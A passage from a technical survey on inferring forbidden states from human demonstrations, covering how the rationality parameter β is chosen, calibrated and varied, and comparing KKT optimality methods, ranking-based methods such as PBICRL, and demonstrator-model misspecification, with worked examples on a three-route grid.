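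A small human study supports fitting β when a task is hard to demonstrate. Seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. To demonstrate, they steered a marker that moved six times a second and kept sliding if they pressed nothing. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations compared with assuming β = 1 (p = 0.02). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered nearly optimally. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the study had only 35 trials from seven people.

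β also affects which kind of data is worth collecting. In their simulations, demonstrations were more informative when people were highly rational and comparisons were more informative when people were noisy, even with the same β for both. The three-route example behaves similarly. At β = 0.1, a demonstrator who takes the middle route when all three are on offer multiplies the odds of a ban on X by 1.73. If the observer offers only the short and middle routes, the same choice multiplies them by 2.22, because the long route is no longer there to absorb random choices. At β = 1 the two factors are nearly equal, at 8.26 and 8.39.

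Jeon and colleagues ran an earlier misspecification test on a different kind of choice. In their simulation, a robot is heading for a goal near lava, and a person can either correct its path or switch it off. The person's choice between the two may itself be evidence about the reward, and it has its own rationality parameter. They varied the learner's assumed value of this parameter from 0 to 10 for people whose true value was 0, 2.5, 5 or 7.5, averaging over 50 random rewards.

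Wrong assumptions about how carefully people chose the type of feedback did the most damage when people chose at random and the learner treated the choice as deliberate. When people chose with some care, assuming the wrong degree of care changed the learner's beliefs very little. Assuming the true degree did not always give the lowest expected regret. This can happen because the measure averages the regret of rewards drawn from the learner's posterior, so an overconfident posterior can score better than a correct one.

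Both papers are about rewards, and neither tests beliefs about forbidden states. The parameter in Jeon and colleagues' test doesn't describe noise in demonstrations. The danger of treating a random choice as a deliberate one, as with the three missed shortcuts, carries over to constraints, but the regret figures and the finding that a low β does little harm do not.

### Units and route lengths

Because β multiplies the reward, doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so no behaviour can reveal the two separately.

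If each step in the example is one metre, a reward of −1 per metre gives a factor of 8.26 for a ban on X. Converting the distances to feet but leaving β at 1 raises the factor to about 700 for the same walk. The correct β per foot is about 0.3.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) addresses the same problem when inferring people's costs from their preferences. It first recovers only the product of each person's β and cost weights, then estimates β by maximum likelihood and divides by it to get the costs. This adds an error proportional to the error in β divided by the estimate of β, so a given error matters most for people who choose almost at random, whose β is small. Constraint inference starts from a known nominal reward, which fixes the units and lets the observer estimate β.

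The effect of β also depends on route length. If the three routes take 20, 40 and 80 steps instead of 2, 4 and 8, a single walk along the middle route at β = 1 multiplies the odds of a ban on X by about 485 million. The middle route is still twice as long as the short one, but the likelihood depends on the number of extra steps, which has grown from 2 to 20. A β that fits behaviour in a room can therefore be far too high for a journey across a city.

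One possible solution is to replace each trajectory's total reward with its average per step, but in this example that removes the preference for short routes entirely. Every step has a reward of −1, so all three routes have an average reward of −1 and are equally probable at any β. The factors for X and Y are then both 1.5, as if the demonstrator were choosing at random.

Dividing every total by one fixed length avoids this. If the divisor is the length of the shortest route, the rewards are −1, −2 and −4 in both the small and the large version, and at β = 1 the factor for X is 3.39 in both. The modeller must use the same divisor under every constraint hypothesis. If the divisor were the length of the shortest route still open, it would change when X closes, so the demonstrated route would have a different reward under each hypothesis and the 1/(1 − p) formula would no longer apply.

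Dividing by length assumes that people judge a detour as a proportion of the journey. This may be reasonable when they choose between whole routes, but it can hide evidence when a long journey contains many separate choices. A two-step detour around a flower bed would hardly affect the likelihood of a 100-step walk, even if every walker notices the flower bed and cares about the two steps. Measuring β on short and long tasks would show which scaling fits better.

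### Telling carelessness from a constraint

If an observer knows neither the demonstrator's rationality β nor the constraints, a missed shortcut could mean either that the demonstrator was careless or that a constraint ruled the shortcut out. Repeated demonstrations can often distinguish the two, because a careless demonstrator should make other kinds of mistakes too.

If X and Y are both open, the probability of the middle route is highest at β ≈ 0.12, where it is 34.6 percent (for β ≥ 0). With a lower β, more walks take the long route, and with a higher β, more take the short route. If X is forbidden and Y is open, the probability of the middle route approaches 100 percent as β increases.

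Ten walks that all take the middle route are therefore hard to explain as noise. Even with β fitted separately under each hypothesis, the data favour a ban on X by about 40,000 to 1. That is much less than the 1.5 billion to 1 obtained by assuming β = 1, but it doesn't depend on an assumed value of β.

If six of the ten walks take the middle route and four the long one, the same comparison gives only about 70 to 1. A demonstrator who often takes eight steps when four would do is probably not choosing carefully, so never taking the two-step route is less surprising. In general, a detour suggests a constraint if the demonstrator takes it consistently, but a mixture of good and bad routes suggests noise.

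With soft constraints, noise and a penalty can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the demonstrator takes the short and middle routes equally often. A penalty of 2 on X would explain this at any β, since it makes the two routes equally good, but so would a β near 0 with no penalty. The observer can distinguish the two explanations by how often the demonstrator takes the long route. This should be a third of all walks at β = 0, but less than 1 percent at β = 1 with a penalty of 2. If the task has no route like this, the observer has to add one or measure β elsewhere.

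### Calibration, sweeps and averaging

A modeller can measure β by watching people do a task known to have no constraints and whose reward is also known. The maximum-likelihood β makes the model's average reward equal the observed average. For example, if X and Y are known to be open and people take the short route on 17 of 20 walks and the middle route on the other 3, the average is 2.3 steps and the estimate of β is 0.91.

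Calibration uses evidence about the people in question, and it was accurate in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, with mean errors in β of about 0.05 to 0.06. It is least reliable when people perform well. At β = 1, five calibration walks have a 52 percent chance of all following the short route, which makes the maximum-likelihood estimate of β infinite. An observer who used that estimate would treat the next detour as proof of a ban. More walks help, as do calibration tasks in which the second-best route is only slightly worse than the best.

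The measurement also has to apply to the constrained task. Scobee and Sastry could record people crossing the same room without the obstacle, but researchers can't remove the speed limit from a busy road to see how people would drive without it. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes people can adopt a calibration reward when asked. They also found that for some simulated biases, such as optimism about good outcomes, the best-fitting β varied from one reward to another.

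A fitted β can also reflect errors by the observer. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer rewards while remaining uncertain about the value of each action. Averaging over that uncertainty flattens the predicted choices, much as lowering β would. Their approximation replaces β with

β / √(1 + 3β²σ²/π²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference in value between two options. If β is 1 and σ is 2, the effective β is 0.67. Even for a perfect demonstrator, the effective β would be only 0.91. An observer with a rough map or an imprecise reward should therefore treat one detour as weaker evidence. Repeated detours need more care, because an error in the map is the same on every walk. Multiplying the flattened probabilities would treat it as a fresh error each time.

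If the rationality parameter can't be calibrated, the modeller can repeat the inference over a range of values and see which conclusions stay the same. The values should increase by a roughly constant ratio, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2, because the units of reward are arbitrary.

| Assumed β | Odds of a ban on X after three middle-route walks, Y open | Probability of a ban on Y after ten middle-route walks, X forbidden |
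|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 to 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 to 1 | 0.994 |
| 0.5 | 39 to 1 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 563 to 1 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 172,000 to 1 | 0.501 |

The evidence favours a ban on X at every value of β, and after ten walks the probability of that ban would be at least 98 percent for all of them. The ban on Y ranges from almost certain to as likely as not, depending on β, so a modeller who does not know β should not report it as a finding. Sweeping β needs no extra data and shows this dependence. But it does not show which value is right, and a modeller can be tempted to choose the one that gives the most plausible constraints.

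Averaging over a prior on β combines the rows into one answer. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1, Y is open, and one demonstrator takes the middle route three times. The probabilities of those three walks are:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X forbidden | 0.215 | 0.947 | 0.581 |
| Nothing forbidden | 0.0414 | 0.0017 | 0.0215 |

The ratio of the averages gives about 27 to 1 for a ban on X. Averaging the two Bayes factors would give 284 to 1, which is wrong because it does not account for how poorly β = 1 explains the walks if X is open. The lower β has a probability of 96 percent if nothing is forbidden, and the higher β has a probability of 82 percent if X is forbidden, so the calculation compares a careless demonstrator on an open map with a fairly careful one on a restricted map.

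With the same prior, and with X known to be forbidden, ten middle-route walks give a probability of 0.70 that Y is forbidden too. This is far below the 0.994 from assuming β = 0.1, so averaging reduces the problem of false constraints at Y but does not remove it.

The average depends on the range of the prior. With β spread evenly between 0 and 1, the three walks favour a ban on X by about 31 to 1. With a range of 0 to 10, the odds rise to about 470 to 1, because most of the prior then falls on demonstrators who would almost never miss an open shortcut. A prior meant to be neutral can therefore amount to a strong claim about human competence. The best basis for a prior is calibration data. Averaging over β also prevents a handful of perfect calibration walks from producing an infinite estimate of β. Without calibration data, the modeller should report the sweep alongside the average.

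### When β varies

Demonstrators differ in skill, and using a single β for all of them can overstate the evidence from the least skilled. Suppose two people each take three walks that miss X, one with β = 1 and the other with β = 0.1. Together, the six walks favour a ban on X by about 2,900 to 1. Assuming β = 1 for both people would give about 317,000 to 1.

When each person's β is unknown, it matters who took which walk. In the averaged example, three middle-route walks by one person gave a ratio of 27 to 1. If three different people take one walk each, and each person's β is independently 0.1 or 1, the ratio is 39 to 1. It is higher because one person's carelessness could explain all three detours, whereas three different people would each have to be careless or unlucky. A data set should therefore record which demonstrator produced each trajectory.

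People can also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models someone whose estimates of the reward approach the truth while β stays fixed. The total error may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error falls to zero. The paper adds that letting β rise without limit over time could model exploration. Someone with a low β takes a mixture of routes, while a newcomer who wrongly believes the short route is slow may take the same detour every day. That repeated detour looks just like the effect of a constraint, and lowering β for the early walks only partly corrects for it. Recording how often each person has done the task before lets the observer compare their early and late walks.

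Attention can vary within a single demonstration too. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves past a laptop at varying distances. The paper gives each feature its own β, so the model can describe someone who is careful about the cup and inattentive to the laptop.

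Only the product of a feature's β and its reward weight affects behaviour, so a demonstrator who doesn't care about the laptop looks the same as one who isn't paying attention to it. More of the same demonstrations cannot resolve this ambiguity. Merker and colleagues use the variation between demonstrations to find the features the robot should be uncertain about. They simulate policies that optimise a feature and policies that ignore it, then check which set's variance is closer to that of the demonstrations. The robot tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that attend to them. In a simulated tabletop task and a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered rewards better than random queries did.

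The same method could find constraints that a demonstrator may have neglected. But low variation is not enough to show that a constraint exists, since everyone may avoid Y to save steps. The simulated comparison would have to include demonstrators who face the same map without a ban on Y.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) study language models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and set β separately for each choice. A second language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and β falls from near 1 towards 0 as that probability rises.

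The test used simulated choices that favoured the biased answer over the sound one three times out of four. On the larger of two data sets, the model trained with varying β gave the sound answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for one trained with β = 1. Other fixed values did no better, because a single lower β weakens the evidence from every choice but the majority still favours the biased answer. The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias, and was at most one percentage point for the four biases it recognised less than 55 percent of the time.

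Horter and colleagues have the judge assess the answer that the person chose, so a sound choice in a misleading situation keeps its full weight. Copying this method for constraint inference would be risky because detours are the evidence for a constraint. A judge that lowered β whenever someone took an inefficient route would discount the walks that reveal a ban on X.

Choosing β according to the route taken would also make the likelihood invalid. If the observer uses β = 1 for walks along the short route and 0.1 for the other two, the probabilities of the three routes add up to 1.46 when nothing is forbidden, and the Bayes factors no longer measure evidence correctly. The observer can safely let β depend on conditions recorded before the choice, such as time pressure, an awkward control interface or the demonstrator's experience, and can estimate its value for each condition from unconstrained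 tasks.

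## Using optimality conditions or rankings instead

The likelihoods described so far require summing over all feasible trajectories or planning again under each hypothesis, and both take a lot of computation in continuous spaces. Two other kinds of methods avoid this. One assumes that each demonstration is optimal, at least among nearby paths, and looks for constraints that would make it so. The other uses a ranking of the demonstrations and compares only the ranked trajectories.

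### Every cheaper trajectory must break a constraint

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator takes the trajectory with the highest nominal reward that the constraints allow. Any trajectory with a higher reward that obeys the known constraints, such as motor limits and the required start and goal, must therefore break the unknown constraint.

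In the three-route example, one walk along the middle route therefore proves that X is forbidden, as it does in the limit of large β. If the short route crossed two unvisited cells instead of one, the walk would prove only that at least one of them is forbidden.

The method divides the space into cells and labels each cell 0 (open) or 1 (forbidden). Every cell on a demonstration must be labelled 0, and every lower-cost trajectory must pass through at least one cell labelled 1. An integer-programming solver finds labellings that satisfy both rules. A cell is certain to be forbidden only if it is labelled 1 in every valid labelling.

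Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling to find lower-cost trajectories. The sampler starts from a trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, and moves a random distance, chosen so that the new trajectory has a lower cost than the demonstration and satisfies the known constraints. It then repeats the process. If the sampler misses some lower-cost trajectories, the method classifies fewer cells with certainty, but it does not mark any open cell as certainly forbidden as long as the demonstrator is optimal.

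Short deviations are the most informative. A shortcut through one unvisited cell shows that the cell is forbidden, while a shortcut through ten shows only that at least one of them is. A later paper by the same group, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019), therefore replaces short stretches of a demonstration. This works when each stretch of an optimal trajectory is itself optimal between its endpoints. Long tasks remain difficult to search, and *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) treats a search over trajectories as infeasible for one comparison and searches over policies instead.

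### Where a path presses against a boundary

An observer can avoid this search by checking only whether a small change would improve the demonstration. Under mild assumptions, a locally optimal solution satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are a set of equations and inequalities.

Suppose someone walks between two points 4 metres apart, with a disc of radius 1 metre centred halfway between them. The shortest path runs straight to the edge of the disc, follows it for 60 degrees, and runs straight to the goal, for a total of 4.51 metres. Record the path as a series of points and let its cost be the sum of the squared distances between neighbours. Each point then behaves as if springs pulled it towards the points before and after it. On the straight stretches the two pulls cancel. On the curve they leave a net pull towards the centre of the disc, and the edge has to push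 back. The KKT conditions for this path are:

- The path stays out of the disc.
- The disc can push the path outwards but can't pull it in.
- The disc pushes only where the path touches it.
- The pushes and pulls cancel at every point.

The observer solves for the constraint together with a Lagrange multiplier that scales the constraint's gradient. The stationarity residual is the part of the cost gradient that the scaled constraint gradients don't cancel, even with the best multipliers. A smaller residual means that the constraint hypothesis fits the demonstration better.

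If the points on the curve are 10 degrees apart, the net pull on each is 0.061. A hypothetical disc of radius 1 can cancel this pull exactly, so the residual is zero. A disc of radius 0.9 doesn't touch the path, so it can't push and the full 0.061 remains at each point. The path would cut through a disc of radius 1.1, so that hypothesis fails the first condition.

The KKT conditions give no information about the other 300 degrees of the edge. A thin crescent behind the touched arc would provide the same push, and the path would still satisfy every condition. Comparing the path with shorter trajectories gives more information here, because the straight line between the endpoints would be open if the obstacle were only a crescent. But that comparison requires the demonstrator to have found the best path overall, while the KKT conditions require only that no small change would shorten the path.

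A zero residual isn't enough to identify a constraint. Walls on both sides of a path can make the residual zero for almost any bend, just as forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't visit maximises the hard-constraint likelihood. The modeller has to limit the shapes a constraint can take or add a prior.

### From consistent constraints to a belief

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, turn the KKT conditions into a likelihood that is 1 if the demonstrations satisfy the conditions under a constraint hypothesis and 0 if they don't. The posterior is the prior with the inconsistent hypotheses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

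Suppose the obstacle is a rectangle and the walker passes over its top. The path determines the top edge but not the bottom edge. If the prior for the bottom edge is uniform between 0 and 4 metres below the top, a point 1 metre below the top and within the rectangle's width has a 75 percent probability of being forbidden. Ten more walks along the same path leave this probability unchanged, because they rule out no further hypotheses.

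The flat likelihood also discards some evidence. A walker can pass a free-standing obstacle on either side, but can only pass above one that reaches the lower wall. If walkers chose equally among the locally best paths, seeing someone pass above would favour the second obstacle by 2 to 1, but the flat likelihood is 1 for both obstacles.

To identify all the consistent hypotheses, the algorithm finds the largest box of parameter values that satisfy the conditions, removes it, and repeats until no such box remains. Chou and colleagues prove that, for constraints made of rectangular blocks, this procedure ends after finitely many rounds and finds every consistent hypothesis.

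They tested the belief by planning with it. In one simulation, a quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size. They had to infer seven parameters from one demonstration, six for the obstacle and one for the limit on control effort. The demonstration reached a squared effort of 97.85 without being restricted by the limit, so the limit could be anywhere from 97.85 to 100, the top of the range considered. A planner using the belief broke an average of 0.54 constraints per run, compared with 1.30 for a planner that enforced a sample of possible constraints and 9.10 for one that avoided only areas certain to be forbidden. The researchers drew the true constraints from the belief itself, so these results measure the planner's performance only when the belief is correct.

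In another simulation, a robot arm hit a box that its constraint model didn't include. No single box was consistent with both the demonstrations and the collision, so the method added a second box and recomputed the belief. An all-or-nothing likelihood can at least expose a bad constraint model when it rules out every hypothesis.

### Choosing the next demonstration

A 2022 method by Chou, Wang and Berenson uses a Gaussian process to represent constraints that need not be sets of boxes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that becomes less certain farther from the data. Here, the unknown function is positive where entry is forbidden and zero on the boundary.

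*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes how that method gets its data. For each moment in a demonstration, the method sets the push from the unknown constraint to zero and checks whether the known constraints can cancel the remaining pulls. If they can't, the demonstrator must have been pressing against an unknown boundary at that moment. This check can miss points where the path touches a boundary without pressing against it. The method then estimates the direction of the push at each contact point and trains the Gaussian process on the points and directions. Only the direction describes the boundary, because the size of the push depends on how hard the path presses.

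The 2025 method also chooses where to request the next demonstration. It draws several possible constraint functions from the posterior and finds the point on each one's boundary where the posterior is most uncertain. It then picks a start and a goal so that the optimal path between them should touch the boundary near that point. It uses one procedure for boundaries that bulge outwards and another for boundaries that curve inwards, since the shape isn't known in advance.

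Qiu and colleagues compared these choices using random starts and goals. They scored each approach by the percentage of sampled positions it correctly classified as allowed or forbidden.

| Simulated system and constraint | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first shape | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot, second shape | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot, third shape | 99.56% | 94.92% |
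| Point mass in the plane, rectangle | 97.62% | 96.92% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass | 99.19% | 94.23% |

Most of the remaining errors were close to the boundaries. The gain was smallest for the rectangle, possibly because a smooth function fits sharp corners poorly. An optimiser generated the demonstrations by solving the same problem that the method assumes the demonstrator solves, so these scores don't measure how well the method would work on human paths. The researchers also tested the method on a real robot arm but gave no accuracy figure, because the arm's seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

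### Learning from safe data alone

The methods above need equations for the system's dynamics. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn the dynamics from the demonstrations and represent the constraint with a neural network. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, combines both optimality arguments and needs no examples of the constraint being violated.

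The first part of the training objective penalises KKT residuals on the demonstrations. Training with the full KKT conditions caused numerical failures or poor performance, so the method treats each step separately and drops the links between neighbouring steps.

The second part takes 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, makes 64 versions with randomly altered actions, and predicts where each would lead. It then scores each version by adding its reward to an estimate of the reward still obtainable from its final state. The method keeps the versions that score higher than the demonstrator's own actions and trains the network to mark them as forbidden. The researchers prove that, if the demonstrator is globally optimal and the predictions are exact, any such version must break the constraint somewhere.

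They checked this on five simulated robot tasks, and between 92 and 100 percent of the selected versions entered a forbidden state. But they compared the violation rate with the rate in a separate data set, not with the rate among the versions the method rejected. Large random changes to a robot's actions may often break constraints whether or not they increase the reward, so it isn't clear how much the selection contributes. On one task, a quarter of the states in the selected versions were allowed. The training objective raises the average score over all 24 steps, so it can turn these allowed states into false constraints.

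Removing one part of the objective at a time shows what each contributes. In one task, a four-legged robot has a speed limit that 77 percent of the steps in a test data set obey. The constraint learned with the KKT part alone accepted 99 percent of the steps, the one learned with the alternatives alone accepted none, and the one learned with both accepted 68 percent. On four of the five tasks, the constraint learned with the KKT part alone ranked allowed and forbidden states little better than chance, or worse. One would expect this if demonstrations are informative only where a constraint boundary restricts them.

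In four simulated mazes, the researchers measured the area shared by the true and inferred forbidden regions as a fraction of their combined area. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method which also learned from trajectories that could break the constraint. They made every method forbid 15 percent of the maze, so the score reflects location and shape more than size.

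A policy trained with the learned constraint broke the four-legged robot's speed limit on 2.8 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE. For a two-legged robot with a forbidden area behind it, the figures were 54 and 83, with standard deviations of 49 and 59 over ten runs, so that difference could be due to chance.

### When the demonstrator is only roughly optimal

The two optimality arguments give different results when the demonstrator doesn't find the best path. Suppose the disc is half a metre higher, so that passing below it takes 4.13 metres and passing above takes 5.11. A demonstrator who passes above still satisfies the KKT conditions, because no small allowed change would shorten the path. But under the shorter-trajectory argument, every path below the disc shorter than 5.11 metres must break a constraint, which wrongly implies an obstacle there.

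Chou and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a demonstration costs at most (1 + δ) times the optimum. A trajectory is then certain to break a constraint only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. In the three-route example, the middle route still proves that X is forbidden for any δ below 1. The path round the original disc is only 12.8 percent longer than the straight line, so setting δ to 0.13 would remove all the evidence for the disc.

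KKT residuals are sensitive to small irregularities. In the disc example, moving one point on a straight stretch 1.5 centimetres sideways creates a residual of 0.06, as large as the pull from the real disc. If the recorder samples ten times as often, the real pull on each point shrinks a hundredfold, and an error of 0.15 millimetres matches it. Human recordings therefore need smoothing, and the observer needs a threshold below which a residual doesn't count as contact.

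For approximately optimal demonstrations, Chou and colleagues still require the path to obey the hypothesised constraint but replace the other optimality conditions with penalties. The solver can then accept a small residual when no hypothesis gives zero. But the size of a residual depends on the units of the cost function and the spacing of the points, and the method assigns it no probability. An observer can rank hypotheses by their residuals, but computing a Bayes factor from them requires a model of how residuals vary when demonstrators make ordinary mistakes.

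Zhang and colleagues give an example of how poorly optimized demonstrations can cause errors. They assumed that the constraint was a single boundary along a track and estimated its position from one trajectory. For the two-legged robot, the estimate was −2.98 and the true value was −3. For a four-legged robot, whose demonstration had larger residuals, the estimate was −2.05, which forbids almost a full unit of open track.

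A consistent safety margin is harder to detect. Someone who always stays 20 centimetres from the disc follows exactly the shortest path around a disc of radius 1.2 metres. The residual for that larger disc is zero, so relaxing the conditions doesn't help.

### Ranked demonstrations

The ranking approach needs no optimal demonstrations, only someone who can tell better ones from worse. Its usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers trajectory i to trajectory j:

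P(i ≻ j) = exp(βR(i)) / [exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j))].

R is the nominal reward minus any penalties for violations. The likelihood models a Boltzmann choice between two options, so its denominator has only two terms and the observer never has to plan a route.

If a judge prefers the middle route to the short one at β = 1, the odds of a hard ban on X rise by a factor of 8.39, the same factor as when a demonstrator chooses between only those two routes. The odds of a ban on Y don't change, because neither route crosses Y. A wrong β can therefore exaggerate the evidence about X, but it can't create evidence about places that no ranked route enters.

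Papadimitriou and Brown ask a judge to sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Their method, PBICRL, then compares every trajectory in a better group with every trajectory in a worse one. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample which features are constrained and how large each penalty is. Sorting 180 trajectories into three groups of 60 gives 10,800 comparisons, and putting one trajectory in the wrong group affects 120 of them. The likelihood treats the comparisons as independent, though the judge made only 180 decisions, so the posterior is probably too confident.

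Because the trajectories differ in length, PBICRL uses the average reward per step. If every step has the same reward before any constraint penalty, a detour no longer lowers a trajectory's score, so a preference for the middle route over the short one now favours a ban on X by at most 2 to 1. Averaging also reduces the effect of brief violations in long trajectories. One step with a penalty of 50 in a 500-step trajectory lowers the average by only 0.1, and at β = 1 the predicted probability that a judge prefers an otherwise identical clean trajectory is just 52.5 percent.

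### How much worse one violation is

A plain ranking records which trajectory is better but not by how much, and the Bradley–Terry probability levels off once the difference in reward is large. With total rewards and β = 1, a penalty of 10 on X gives a 99.97 percent probability that the judge prefers the middle route to the short one, and a penalty of 100 gives almost exactly 100 percent. Favouring the larger penalty by 20 to 1 would therefore take about 8,900 unanimous comparisons.

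Comparisons with a known cost would be more informative. If a judge would rather walk 50 extra steps than cross X, the penalty for crossing X is probably above 50. This works only if the data include such trade-offs and the model keeps the cost of extra steps, which per-step averaging can remove.

Papadimitriou and Brown instead subtract a margin m from the better trajectory's score:

P(i ≻ j) = exp(βR̄(i) − m) / [exp(βR̄(i) − m) + exp(βR̄(j))],

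where R̄ is the average reward per step. A pair now gets a high likelihood only if the gap in average reward is well above m/β. The judge says roughly how the gaps between groups compare, and the researchers try different margins until the inferred rewards reproduce that ratio. The information about severity comes from this extra judgement.

With the margin, the formula also no longer gives the probability of the judge's answer. If two trajectories have equal rewards and m is 2.9, each order gets a value of 0.052, but the two probabilities should sum to 1 because the judge must choose one order. The margin helps to fit the penalties, but the result isn't strictly a Bayesian posterior.

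In the main test, a point moved towards a goal past two forbidden regions with true penalties of 10 and 100. Each of the three groups contained 60 demonstrations. Without margins, PBICRL identified the two constrained features but didn't capture how much worse the second region was. A version without the yes-or-no variable for each constraint also penalised features that should have had no penalty. The researchers then specified that the gap between bad and very bad demonstrations was about four times the gap between good and bad ones. With margins of 0, 2.9 and 6 for the three pairs of groups, the inferred penalties moved much closer to the true ones. The researchers took this ratio from the true rewards, and a person might not judge it as accurately.

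A second test used a simulated robot arm with penalties of 20 and 100, and the judge indicated that the two gaps were about equal. In the last two tests, the method also had to locate a boundary that a running robot should not cross. Papadimitriou and Brown compared the method with Gaurav and colleagues' budget-based method.

| | Two-legged robot, boundary at 8 | Four-legged robot, boundary at 10 |
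|---|---|---|
| True penalty | 50 | 100 |
| Squared error, PBICRL | 0.073 | 0.20 |
| Squared error, budget-based method | 69.7 | 103.4 |
| Running time, PBICRL | 3,298 s | 3,165 s |
| Running time, budget-based method | 20,650 s | 22,703 s |

The budget-based method put the boundary near the robots' starting positions. But it received 200 good demonstrations, some with violations, while PBICRL received 100 good and 100 bad ones with labels. The gap in accuracy may be due as much to the labels as to the likelihood. PBICRL was six to seven times faster, mainly because it doesn't train a new policy for each hypothesis.

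The labels are also the main drawback of this approach. Someone has to break the constraint, at least in a simulator, and a judge who knows the constraint has to recognise the violation. The examples must separate the possible causes of a violation. If every bad trajectory crosses both a flower bed and the lawn beside it, the rankings can't show which one is forbidden.

### Which family to use

The table shows how much the odds of a ban increase under each model in the three-route example, given either walks along the middle route or a judge's preference for the middle route over the short one. The maximum-entropy and ranking rows use β = 1, and the factors for each cell assume the other cell is open.

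| Demonstrator model | Ban on X, one observation | Ban on X, ten observations | Ban on Y, one observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 8.26 | 1.5 billion | 1.002 |
| Exact global optimality | certain | certain | 1 |
| Ranking by total reward | 8.39 | 1.7 billion | 1 |
| Ranking by average reward | 2 | 1,024 | 1 |

Optimality conditions are preferable when the demonstrator is a motion planner or a highly practised operator, the cost function is known, and the constraint has a simple shape in continuous space. A single path can then locate part of the boundary precisely, whereas a maximum-entropy model would need many simulated runs to estimate how often demonstrators would have crossed it.

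Rankings suit tasks that people can judge better than they can perform, especially if labelled failures already exist or are harmless to produce in a simulator. They are also better when replanning under each hypothesis would take too long, or when the severity of a violation matters and the judge can estimate it.

When the demonstrators are ordinary people and the recordings contain only acceptable behaviour, a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy likelihood is usually the safer choice. Under such a likelihood, one odd detour counts as weak evidence of a constraint and ten identical detours count as strong evidence, whereas under an exact optimality condition the first detour counts as proof.

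## Testing whether the demonstrator model is wrong

A careless demonstrator misses an open shortcut on some walks but takes it on others, and under a hard-constraint likelihood the first crossing rules out a ban. A demonstrator who doesn't know about the shortcut never takes it. In the three-route example at β = 1, each of this person's walks multiplies the odds of a ban on X by 8.26, so ten walks multiply them by about 1.5 billion even though there is no ban.

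With independent demonstrations, belief moves towards the hypothesis that best predicts the demonstrator's actual behaviour, even if that hypothesis is false. On average, each walk changes the log odds between two hypotheses by the difference in their KL divergences from that behaviour. Someone who doesn't know the short route takes the middle one on 98.2 percent of walks and the long one on the rest. The model predicts exactly these frequencies if X is forbidden, so that hypothesis has a divergence of zero even though it is false. The true hypothesis, that nothing is forbidden, has a divergence of log 8.26, or 2.11.

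Even a small systematic error in the demonstrator model compounds as demonstrations accumulate. Suppose the model predicts that 1 percent of demonstrators would cross a certain cell, but none ever do, for a reason unrelated to any rule. Each walk then raises the odds that the cell is banned by about 1 percent, so a thousand walks multiply those odds by about 23,000.

### Demonstrators who don't know the map

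*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies observers who are wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In the paper's example, a supermarket sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging. An observer who thinks the shopper compared both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

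They simulated people who picked the best of a random set of routes across a grid containing lava. A robot inferred the reward from each person's choice but assumed a different set of routes. In most cases the mistake was too small to change the robot's best policy. When the robot's set contained all the person's routes plus a better one, as with the unknown short route, the mean loss of reward was 0.23. When the person also had routes that the robot left out, the mean rose to 2.06 because of a few extreme cases. The person's choice could then be the worst route in the robot's set, which led the robot to infer the opposite of the true reward.

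Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should lean towards assuming a large set of options. This advice can cause errors when the goal is to infer constraints, because a ban would explain why the person didn't use any route that the observer wrongly added. In their tests, adding options that the person lacked tended to leave the robot less confident than it should have been, but in the three-route example it makes the observer far too confident.

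Freedman and colleagues point out that if a person takes a route the observer thought impossible, the observer's model is immediately shown to be wrong. But a person who knows fewer routes than the observer assumes never does this, and their walks look the same as those of someone obeying a ban on X. To distinguish the two cases, the observer can show the person the whole map and record another walk. If the person then takes the short route through X, X is open.

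If that is impossible, the observer can include ignorance in the likelihood. Suppose each person has a 5 percent chance of not knowing the short route. However many times one person walks the middle route, the evidence then favours a ban on X by at most 20 to 1, because ignorance would explain every walk. If ten people each walk it once, the evidence favours a ban by about 67 million to 1, provided that their ignorance is independent. If they all learned the area from the same incomplete map, the 20 to 1 limit applies again.

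### Short planning horizons

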